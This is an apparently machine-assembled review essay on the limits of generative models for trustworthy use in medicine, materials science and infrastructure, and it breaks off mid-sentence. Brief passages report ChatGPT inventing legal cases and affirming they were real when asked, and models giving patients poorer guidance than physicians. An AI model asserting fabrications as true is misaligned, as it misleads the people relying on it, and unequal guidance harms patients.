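# Limits of generative statistical models for trustworthy AI in high-stakes domains

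## What generative models do, and what high-stakes use demands

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as sentences, photographs, crystal structures or weather maps, and then generates new examples from that distribution. Such models are now used or proposed for use in medicine, materials science and the running of infrastructure, where a wrong output can injure a patient, waste months of laboratory work or leave a town without power. People disagree about whether to rely on them in these fields, partly because they dispute facts, such as how often the models err, and partly because they mean different things by "trustworthy" or have different systems in mind.

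### How a generative model works

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set the problem up as follows. Some unknown distribution, p_data, produced the examples. A neural network defines a second distribution, p_φ, where φ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. Training changes φ to bring p_φ close to p_data, and generation means drawing a sample from p_φ. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising it amounts to making the training examples as probable as possible, so in practice developers minimise

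−(1/N) Σ log p_φ(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

over the N training examples x⁽ⁱ⁾. The formula has no term for truth. A sentence counts in the sum because someone wrote it, and a false sentence that many people wrote counts many times.

A large language model (LLM) is a generative model of text. It treats a text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and breaks the probability of the whole string into a product:

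p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To write, the program computes the probability of each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) gives the example of "The sun rises in the …". "East" is the likely continuation, but "west" and "morning" have some probability too. A program that draws at random, without looking up where the sun rises, will now and then pick one of them.

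That is only the first stage of building a current LLM. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a second stage, post-training, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and coding, outputs that a program can verify as correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rewards for verifiable answers make correctness part of the training objective, at least where such a check exists, but the output is still a sample from a learned distribution.

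Diffusion models take another route, and start from noise. In the standard version, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) sets out, developers take a training example and corrupt it in many small steps. Step t turns xₜ₋₁ into

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much of it the step adds. After enough steps nothing of the original remains. A neural network then learns to undo the corruption. Given fresh noise, it removes a little at a time until a new example appears.

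The recipe became famous for images, but it works on anything that numbers can describe. *MatterGen* (Zeni and colleagues, 2023) describes a crystal by its atom types, atom coordinates and lattice (the repeating cell that holds the atoms), and denoises all three together (*Generative Models for Crystalline Materials*, 2025). *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for the weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at the two previous time steps, generates the state 12 hours later by denoising, feeds that result back in and continues to day 15. Each run gives a different forecast, and a set of runs, called an ensemble, shows how widely the weather might vary.

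### The contrast with a classifier

Some of the strongest evidence for AI in medicine concerns classifiers rather than generative models. A classifier assigns an input a category or a score. Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, is a convolutional neural network, which picks out local patterns in an image. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 biopsy-proven cancers. It gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marks the suspicious regions.

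*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of the program with about 106,000 women. According to Lund University, the score helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read the images, and the marks helped the radiologists examine them. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the program and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service.

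Researchers can obtain figures like these because the score is simple and a later diagnosis shows whether the screening was correct. An LLM that writes a full report on the same mammogram can place a lesion in the wrong breast, invent an earlier scan, or describe everything correctly and recommend the wrong follow-up. Researchers have to decide what counts as an error in such a report before they can measure how often errors occur. So MASAI's results, though good, are little help in deciding whether to trust an LLM's report.

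Generative models differ from classifiers more in their output than in how they work. An LLM restricted to answering "yes" or "no" acts as a classifier. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base a theory of LLM errors on the fact that any language model can be used to classify text as valid or invalid.

### Terms for error and assurance

A *hallucination* is a plausible output that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes a physician who asked ChatGPT for a source and received a citation that named a real journal and people who had published in it, but the article did not exist. Kalai and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world.

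*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs correctly over a stated range of use. An LLM that drafts discharge letters correctly 99 times in 100 for adult surgical patients is 99% reliable for those patients, but its reliability for newborns is unknown. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. It may affect a mammogram classifier when a clinic changes the exposure settings on its X-ray machine. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* examines this case with an artificial breast.

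*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives a 70% chance of storm damage to a power line on 100 occasions, damage should follow on about 70 of them. The word is also used more loosely, which can mislead. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* notes that Transpara's makers calibrate it so that roughly 10% of examinations fall into each score. A score of 10 therefore places an examination in the most suspicious tenth but does not give the probability of cancer.

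*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far off a prediction may be, and with what probability. For example, a grid operator can use GenCast's ensemble to plan for a range of wind power instead of a single figure. *Abstention* means that a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. For example, an LLM might decline to give a safe dose of a drug for a child with a rare disease.

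People often confuse the last two terms. *Verification* shows that a system or an output meets a stated specification, and *validation* shows that the specification or model matches the real situation. For example, an engineer verifies a dam's control software by showing that the simulated water never passes the limit, and validates the simulation by showing that the real reservoir fills the way the simulated one does. Verified software can still cause a flood if nobody has validated the simulation.

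### What "trustworthy" means

People have called AI systems trustworthy because they are accurate, fair, safe or explainable, or because users trust them. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that these criteria leave open whether a particular person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They call reliance with such grounds "warranted". They set three conditions for it and also presuppose accuracy.

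The first condition is epistemic humility. A system must signal the limits of its competence in a form the user can act on, and keep doing so when the user asks again. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate the failure with *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were.

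High-stakes use also requires epistemic access, the user's practical ability to inspect and challenge the basis of an output. A list of citations is not enough, because a real source may not support the sentence that cites it.

They call the last condition resistance to epistemic injustice, meaning that a system must not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. Their medical example comes from IatroBench, a test that put 22 clinical cases to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The models gave fuller guidance in response to the physician's version, although the clinical facts were identical. In their view, a system must reach the threshold on every condition, so a surplus on one cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

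The framework identifies what evaluators should look for, but Karnatak and colleagues leave the thresholds to context. They also presuppose accuracy, which most of the dispute is about. They limit the framework to systems whose outputs shape what people believe, so it fits an LLM that advises a doctor much better than a program that adjusts a valve.

Even so, it brings out an important distinction between trusting an output and trusting a system. Suppose an LLM drafts 1,000 discharge summaries, and 10 contain a serious error. The system is right 99% of the time, but a doctor reading one summary knows only that it has a 1% chance of containing a serious error. Now suppose the model also flags 50 summaries as doubtful, including 9 of the 10 with errors. The drafts are no better, but the chance of an error is now 18% in a flagged summary and about 0.1% in an unflagged one, so the doctor knows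 which summaries to check most carefully.

Such signals work only if people understand them. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a question-answering tool for policy professionals. When it drew on about 50 reports, it declined 40–70% of questions, and users took the refusals for incompetence. After the collection grew past 4,000 reports, the tool declined fewer than 10% of questions, and users began to see refusals as judgements about the evidence.

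Grounds for trust can also come from outside the model. A generator that is wrong nine times in ten may still be useful if an easy test can identify the correct output. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an account by Ferrario in which confidence in a system is justified when it comes from a reliable process for judging such systems, which is closer to how a hospital buys equipment.

### How the three domains differ

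| Domain | Cost of an error | When the error shows | Checking before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Injury or death, usually one patient at a time | Within minutes, or after years | Possible if a clinician has the time and the knowledge |
| Materials | Mostly wasted laboratory work | When a laboratory makes and tests the candidate | Routine, but slow and expensive |
| Infrastructure | Harm to many people at once | Immediately in a blackout, after years in a weakening bridge | Feasible for ordinary conditions, hard for rare ones |

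A medical error can stay hidden long after it is made. In mammography, nobody can tell on the day of the screening which all-clears are wrong, so Gommers and colleagues had to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

In materials science, laboratories must confirm computer-generated candidates by experiment before anyone uses them, as *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of LLMs across academic fields, points out. These experiments screen out bad candidates, but they are expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Generative Models for Materials Discovery* (2025) notes that a model often suggests a catalyst without explaining why it should work, so experimenters have little to evaluate until they make it. The same review warns that models can design toxic or unstable compounds, which are hazardous to test.

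Infrastructure is the most mixed of the three domains. Forecasters can check every GenCast forecast against the actual weather within 15 days, which gives them thousands of checks in a season. No such record exists for dam failures, and the failure rates that engineers require for critical equipment can be too low to observe directly. *LLMs4All* adds that many engineering models need guarantees of stability that a language model cannot enforce. An error rate that would be excellent in a materials laboratory could therefore be unacceptable in a hospital or a control room.

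### From a list of requirements to four positions

In July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus argued that LLMs learn to produce what is plausible and "not necessarily *correct*". Lenat had spent decades building Cyc, a system that draws conclusions from hand-written knowledge by explicit rules. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of LLMs. They listed sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Most concern reasoning and self-knowledge, such as tracing an answer back to its sources and revising a conclusion when new facts arrive. A hospital would probably not require all sixteen, since the twelfth includes understanding and making jokes.

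The list of sixteen capabilities doesn't include an error rate. A system could have all of them and still be wrong too often, and Transpara, which has almost none, did well in a randomised trial. Lenat and Marcus were writing about general AI, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that sound reasoning and a good track record are separate grounds for trust. Much of the later argument depends on which of the two people want.

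They proposed joining LLMs to a reasoning system like Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with their diagnosis but notes that Cyc is closed and proprietary, and has had a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it.

By late 2025 the criticism had widened. In *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2025) criticized LLMs and the systems built on them for lacking uncertainty quantification and failing to capture even elementary scientific laws. In November the European Parliament's research service published a short note by Kemp (2025), *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?*. Kemp contrasts "GenAI-optimists", who expect more data, computing power and added checks to bring accuracy, with "GenAI-pessimists", who see progress on these faults slowing. Kemp worries that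 models with billions of parameters and almost no built-in assumptions fit noise as if it were pattern, and give bizarre results on cases outside their training data. Kemp recommends that the EU direct more of its funding to alternatives.

It offers no measurements, and its claims about limits fit poorly with the gains in mathematics, coding and science that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded three months later. But the same report found that current techniques could not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require.

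This argument has produced four positions. Sceptics, including Coveney and Highfield, hold that statistical generation alone will not become reliable enough for high-stakes use. A second group would trust a model for a given use once it has performed well enough in fair tests of that use. A third would tolerate the model's errors and rely on an independent check, such as an experiment, a simulation or a proof checker, to stop bad outputs before they do harm. The fourth wants different architectures: world models, which predict how a situation will change; energy-based models, which score candidate answers and search for a good one; models that build in physical law; or systems that reason by explicit rules.

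These camps overlap. Lenat and Marcus doubt LLMs on their own but would keep them as half of a hybrid system. Lai and colleagues class energy-based models as generative models, so replacing generative models with energy-based ones may be a smaller change than it sounds.

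## The case that statistical generation cannot be made reliable enough

Everyone in this dispute accepts that generative models make mistakes, but the sceptics think the mistakes come from the method itself. They argue that a model that learns which outputs are probable will keep producing some that are probable but false, and that no affordable amount of data or computing power will make these errors rare enough for medicine or engineering. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, who both work on computer simulation, have quantified this claim. Roger Highfield, Gary Marcus and the philosopher Duncan Pritchard defend the same claim or a similar one on other grounds.

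### What it costs to reduce the error

Before running a large simulation, a scientist wants to know how fast its error will shrink as the computer does more work. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, ask the same of LLMs. For many methods the error follows a power law,

ε = (N / N_c)^(−α),

where ε is the error, N the amount of some resource, N_c a constant that sets the scale, and α the exponent. To divide the error by k, one has to multiply the resource by k^(1/α). When α is small, that number becomes enormous.

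In 2020 a team at OpenAI measured how the loss of LLMs, the quantity that training minimises, falls as the models grow. Coveney and Succi take the exponents for this fall from that work, treat the loss as an error, and use 0.1 as a generous round figure for the exponent. They compare this rate with that of Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples and which scientists already consider slow.

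| Resource | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the error | Increase needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo samples | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| LLM, generous reference | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| LLM training data | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | about 34 billion times |
| LLM parameters | 0.075 | about 10,000 times | about 22 trillion times |
| LLM computing | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

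If the world's data doubled every year, an exponent of 0.1 would mean that the information a model got from it doubled once a decade. Coveney and Succi argue that LLMs improve too little with added resources to make scaling them worthwhile. They concede that, despite their paper's title, LLMs have not hit a wall, which they define as the point where the exponent turns negative and more resources make the results worse.

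They also argue that LLMs do remarkably well given the difficulty of the problem, though still not well enough for science. A text of 100 ten-letter words is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To achieve an exponent of 0.1 there, a conventional method that covers the space with a grid would need an "order of accuracy" of 100, and most grid methods have an order of 2.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, adopt Sharma and Kaplan's explanation of the low exponents. If the data vary in only d independent directions, that d-dimensional space can be divided into N small cubes of side s, where N = s^(−d). A model that makes the best straight-line approximation inside each cube has an error of about s² and a squared error of about s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). Any data set with more than 40 independent directions then has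 an exponent below 0.1. Succi and colleagues estimate around 100 directions for LLMs' data, which gives an exponent of 0.04, and jagged data would lower it further. If they are right, the slow improvement with scale comes mostly from the complexity of the data, and better engineering will not remove it.

### Fat tails and chance patterns

In the earlier paper, Coveney and Succi attributed the low exponents to the way neural networks learn. A network that turned bell-curve inputs into bell-curve outputs could learn very little. Nonlinear layers change the shape of the distribution, and in complex systems the result often has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Averages then settle slowly, because one extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. They therefore suspect that the mechanism that lets an LLM learn also lets its errors accumulate,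 especially when developers train it on text from other models.

The paper does not measure fat tails in LLMs. It acknowledges that a distribution can depart from the bell curve without having fat tails, and that common activation functions seem to guard against them. Its numerical illustration also contains a mistake. For a fat-tailed distribution cut off at 100, it calculates a measure of spread 100 times the ordinary standard deviation and concludes that a scientist would need 10,000 times as many samples. But the paper's own definition of that measure requires a fourth root, which reduces the 100 to about 3 and the 10,000 to about 10. Rare, extreme errors still matter most in a power grid, but the paper does not establish that LLMs are especially prone to them.

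Coveney, writing with Succi and separately with Highfield, also relies on a result by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo about spurious correlations, defined as regularities that a random process could have produced. A record of 16 coin tosses, for example, will often contain repeats that look like a pattern. Calude and Longo count the strings of n binary digits that have enough real regularity to be shortened by a fraction κ. About 2^((1−κ)n) of the 2ⁿ possible strings do, a share of 2^(−κn). With κ at 0.13, which Coveney and Succi treat as close to the maximum, the share for a string of 1,024 digits is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. They conclude that chance patterns far outnumber true ones as a data set grows, so adding data cannot solve the problem and may worsen it.

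The theorem falls far short of supporting that conclusion. The count treats every string as equally likely, but people do not write strings at random. Chance patterns also fail on new text, so if they dominated what LLMs learn, the loss on new text would stop falling as the training data grew. It has kept falling. A more dangerous kind of false pattern is one that holds consistently in the data for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model may learn to recognise the machine, pass every test on that hospital's images, and fail at another hospital. Training on more images from the first hospital would only reinforce the mistake.

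### Failure outside the training data

Coveney and Succi put little weight on tests that use held-back examples from the same source as the training data, because they think such tests measure memory more than learning. Coveney and Highfield maintain that a model's reliability "collapses" on cases unlike those it learned from. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does well on proteins that resemble known ones but worse on unfamiliar ones. Newer programs that predict how proteins and drug molecules fit together sometimes give answers that break the laws of physics and chemistry. Coveney and Highfield add that AI weather models cannot forecast storms or heat waves more extreme than any in their training records.

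In *Statistics versus Understanding*, Marcus describes the same weakness in language. He and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, an early LLM, a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued: "drink it. You are now dead." Image generators asked for someone writing with the left hand tended to draw the person using the right hand, because most pictures show that. Marcus attributes these errors to the common case overriding the one the user described.

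These models are several generations old. Belle, in *The reality of Generative AI*, gives a more recent example, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most of the LLMs people tried recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Such puzzles are poor evidence of how often models fail, because people collect and share the failures. But a patient with ordinary symptoms and one unusual fact in the notes poses the same kind of problem, and the unusual fact may decide the treatment.

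A model would do less damage if its users could tell when its output was unreliable, but Coveney and Highfield think current methods of uncertainty quantification are not good enough for this. Developers can run a network many times with some of its neurons switched off at random, or replace each of its weights with a range of values, but both methods typically underestimate the true uncertainty. Physical simulations also have the advantage that some of their uncertain inputs can be measured, whereas a neural network's weights are not physical quantities that anyone can measure. For example, if a simulation of blood flow is uncertain because nobody knows the stiffness of an artery, a doctor can measure the artery.

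That is a good point, but Coveney and Highfield overstate it when they say current AI lacks uncertainty quantification. GenCast's ensembles are one form of it, and forecasters can compare their spread with the actual weather every day. The criticism fits best where outcomes arrive late or hardly ever. Their argument about parameter counts is weak. They note that a trillion-parameter model has more parameters than there are distinct 32-bit numbers, about four billion, so many parameters must share a value, and they conclude that these parameters are redundant. But two parameters with the same value still multiply different inputs, so sharing a value does not make them redundant.

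### Predicting orbits without gravity

The best experimental evidence for the sceptics comes from planetary motion. Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton explained why with a law of force that also covers tides and cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to make Kepler's predictions also learns Newton's law.

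Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, to predict the planets' next positions. The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer a little further to predict the force on each planet, supplying 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. A model that had already learned something like Newtonian mechanics should have needed little help, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance between them, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. To see what rule its predictions followed, they repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula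 that best fitted them. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². For one sample of solar systems the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance, and it found a different formula for each of five samples. When a comparison model received the true masses and positions as input, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board from the moves. It often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The model had retained only as much information about the board as it needed to predict moves.

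Coveney and Highfield conclude from the orbit result that the whole approach is flawed, and compare LLMs to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that predicted the planets well for the wrong reasons. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests a narrower conclusion. It traces part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Its internal map of space was still blurred after training, and a network cannot work out a force that depends on distance if its distances are wrong.

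In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. When given 100 past positions, the model internally encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, as in Kepler's description of orbits. With only the last two positions, it encoded the force instead, with an R² of about 0.999.

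Transformers can therefore learn Newtonian force from data, but the result still gives sceptics some support. Limiting the model to two positions builds in the assumption that a planet's next move depends only on its position and velocity, which is a good part of Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues also knew what to look for inside the network, and did not test whether the model could use the force on a new task. The biggest problem for anyone who judges models by their accuracy is that the version that fitted ellipses made better predictions. A developer choosing between the two on a standard test would have picked the one without the force, and would have discovered the difference only when something, such as a passing star, pushed a planet off its ellipse.

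### Reliable but not safe

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative models are usually right but argues that people still should not trust them. Pritchard distinguishes trust in a person, such as a tax adviser who can betray a client, from trust in an object, such as a car that can only disappoint its driver by failing to start.

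An informant must at least believe what they say to deserve personal trust. Pritchard borrows an example from Jennifer Lackey of a creationist who teaches evolution, and teaches it well, because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on the lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. According to Pritchard, generative AI does not understand its output, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve it. Treating it as an honest informant is the same kind of mistake as treating a thermometer as one. Pritchard acknowledges that some philosophers and scientists dispute the claim about understanding, but a hospital is buying a tool, so the argument about objects matters more here.

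On this view, an object deserves trust only if its success is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed. A parachute with a design flaw that makes it almost fail on every jump may still open 99% of the time. It is statistically reliable but not safe, and nobody should jump with it. Knowledge also requires safety. A person can know that their lottery ticket has lost by reading the result in a good newspaper, but not by reasoning from the odds alone. Reasoning from the odds is almost certain to give the right answer, but it would have given the wrong one if a few balls had fallen differently.

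Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the faulty parachute because, unlike an expert who makes a mistake, a model isn't trying to get the answer right. It gives true answers because it imitates experts, and nothing else steers it toward the truth, so it could easily give a false one. As evidence, Pritchard cites the way changing a few pixels, which a person wouldn't notice, can turn a correct description of a picture into nonsense. Pritchard also notes that models usually withdraw an invention as soon as a user challenges it, but this evidence is less convincing, because in *Mata v. Avianca* ChatGPT told the lawyer that its invented cases were real when he asked.

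Pritchard applies the argument to generative AI as a whole, but it depends on how easily a model goes wrong, which varies with the question. Rewording a request for the capital of France will hardly ever change the answer, while rewording a request for an obscure legal precedent may well produce a different made-up case. Engineers can also make an unsafe object safe by adding a backup. If a skydiver's two parachutes each fail independently once in 100 jumps, both fail together once in 10,000. Pritchard's case is therefore strongest against a user who knows only a model's average error rate. Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them, which a user can get by checking.

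### Loss is not the same as error

The scaling argument depends on treating loss as error, which Coveney and Succi concede is "not entirely correct". A simulation with no error has reproduced its target, whereas an LLM with too low a loss on its training text may just have memorised it. A slightly wrong guess at the next word also often does no harm. The power law concerns next-word prediction, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls the language modelling task, so it does not give the error rate for a discharge summary.

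Text also has an irreducible loss. Any of a hundred words may follow "The patient complained of", and even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which one the doctor chose. DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, known as Chinchilla, allowed for this minimum and found that the loss above it fell with an exponent of about 1/3. At that rate, halving the excess loss takes 8 times the resources and cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times, which is a large increase but far less than 10 billion times.

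Succi and colleagues reply that the floor makes no practical difference. As a model grows, the floor makes up more of its total loss, so the effective exponent of the total falls towards zero, and for modern LLMs it is already low. Their algebra is correct, but it supports their critics. Suppose the loss starts at 1, the floor is 0.1, and the resources grow a millionfold. With an exponent of 1/3, the excess over the floor falls from 0.9 to 0.009, so the model has removed 99% of the loss it could remove. The total is now 0.109, and its effective exponent is below 0.03, which looks terrible because there is almost no removable loss left.

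For high-stakes use, what makes up the floor matters more than the slope. Some of it is freedom of wording, which is harmless. The rest is missing information, which may not be. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task,

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. For a formal proof or a fully specified program the ceiling is 1, as long as all correct versions count as the same answer. For a diagnosis it stays below 1 until someone supplies the missing test results. For creative writing it never reaches 1, because readers disagree about what is good.

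Scores on public tests fit this pattern. Majumdar finds that where the leading models have similar scores on a mathematics test, those scores are close to perfect, while on some ambiguous question-answering tests their scores are similar but well below perfect.

Citizens and Technology Lab's *Statistical Inference and (In)correctness* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to design a building but doesn't mention, or doesn't know, that the site is on a flood plain. Improving the design would take a site survey, not a larger model, and a human architect without the survey would have the same limitation.

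Success at a task can also rise much faster than loss falls. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins the answer. Cutting the error per step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of a correct answer from 13% to 37%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 90%. (Errors compound in long outputs for the same reason.) Where a program can check the answers, a model can also try again. A model that is right once in 100 independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. This takes 500 times as much computation as a single attempt, but it doesn't require training a larger model.

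Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can also improve models, and the 2020 exponents do not cover them. Coveney and Succi say that their article considers only LLMs, not "reasoning" models, and that the loss is an even poorer guide to the latter. They contrast OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which relied on sheer size, with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. GPT-4.5 cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and wrote better, but in their judgement it brought nothing substantial in mathematics or science. This supports their view that enlarging models was giving diminishing returns, but by then developers could also improve models by training them to reason.

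### The proofs of 2026

Coveney and Succi wrote in 2025 that raising LLMs to the standards of scientific inquiry was "intractable by any reasonable measure". In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler versions within days. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. These results contradict Belle's view that genuinely new insights from such systems are "arguably impossible", as well as any version of the sceptics' case that rules out original and correct scientific work.

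The proofs do not contradict the scaling law, which predicts the resources needed to lower a model's loss, not those needed to prove a theorem. They do show that the law was the wrong basis for estimating what mathematics would require. Proof is also a task on which Majumdar's ceiling is 1 and one success makes up for any number of failures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems before the October release of results on 372 of them. Mathematicians had good reason to be impressed by results on fewer than one problem in ten, but a clinic would switch off a system that gave a useful answer to only one patient in ten.

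The sceptics have a stronger case on tasks like those in the clinic, where a system must be right nearly every time and no program can immediately check whether it was. Rewards for verifiable answers are harder to design for such tasks, and repeated attempts only produce more answers for someone to check. Coveney and Highfield anticipated this when they wrote that reasoning models lack agreed measures of reliability outside areas like coding and mathematics. These difficulties are a reason to expect slower progress on discharge summaries than on theorems, but they do not limit how good the summaries can become.

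The orbit experiments give a more specific reason for caution. Two models can predict almost equally well but learn completely different things, and the difference may stay hidden until conditions change. A hospital that buys a model because it performed well elsewhere therefore needs some evidence from its own patients, however large the model is. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest using an LLM to propose candidates, and would allow it to hallucinate as long as other parts of the system evaluate the candidates and decide which to keep.

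## The case that generative models can earn trust through measured performance

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients may learn that the model works well but not why. Some philosophers of medicine and computing think the hospital can then rely on the model for the tested use.

### Evidence before explanation

Doctors would have to give up many drugs if they used only those with a known mechanism. They gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists still do not know exactly how lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder, but they prescribe it because it works in trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses this feature of medicine to defend opaque algorithms. He argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete and precarious, explaining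 a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy.

Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted sudden death. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

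In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give the argument a general form, which they call computational reliabilism. Their subject is computer simulations, which run through far more steps than a person can follow. They borrow Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. A scientist may therefore believe a simulation's result without being able to trace the calculation, if there is evidence that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

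Testers can measure whether a success could easily have been a failure. They change the wording of a question or the format of a file, run the system again and count how often the answer changes. These tests require more than a high score, and they answer part of Pritchard's complaint about the parachute that nearly fails on every jump.

People trust experts whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and struggle to explain how, so hospitals judge radiologists by their training, exams and record. On this view, a hospital should compare an LLM with whoever would otherwise do the work. Suppose junior doctors make a serious error in 2% of discharge summaries and an LLM in 1%. Rejecting the LLM because it makes errors would leave patients with twice as many serious errors. However, average error rates don't measure how widely a single flaw can spread.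 Doctors differ in their mistakes, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so one flaw can affect every hospital that uses it.

The comparison with drugs also sets a stricter standard than it seems to, because regulators approve a drug for a stated condition, dose and group of patients. A trial of an LLM for drafting discharge summaries would not show whether its advice on doses is reliable.

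A well-known case shows why the exact use matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a model trained on data from pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Critics of opaque models like this example because the researchers found the problem by reading the rules the model had learned. A defender of outcome-based trust can reply that nobody had tested the model for sending people home, and that a trial of that use would have exposed the danger. That is true, but the trial would have exposed it by harming patients.

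### Size, error and confidence

Generative models could earn trust through measured performance more easily if larger models made fewer errors and the remaining errors were easier to predict. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects by comparing two sizes from each of two families of open models, Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), on trivia questions, school mathematics and short programming tasks. They estimated uncertainty in four ways, including semantic entropy, which involves asking the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing and calculating how widely they spread over the groups, with zero meaning that all the answers agree.

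The larger models tended to be more accurate and to have lower average uncertainty. Ou and colleagues call this an empirical scaling law and conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated.

Two sizes per family are too few to establish a law, and the biggest of these models is tiny beside the ones a hospital would buy. Nor does lower uncertainty amount to better calibration, since a model can become surer of itself faster than it becomes more accurate. Their own measurements for Qwen3 on trivia questions, with the models reasoning before they answered, show the difference:

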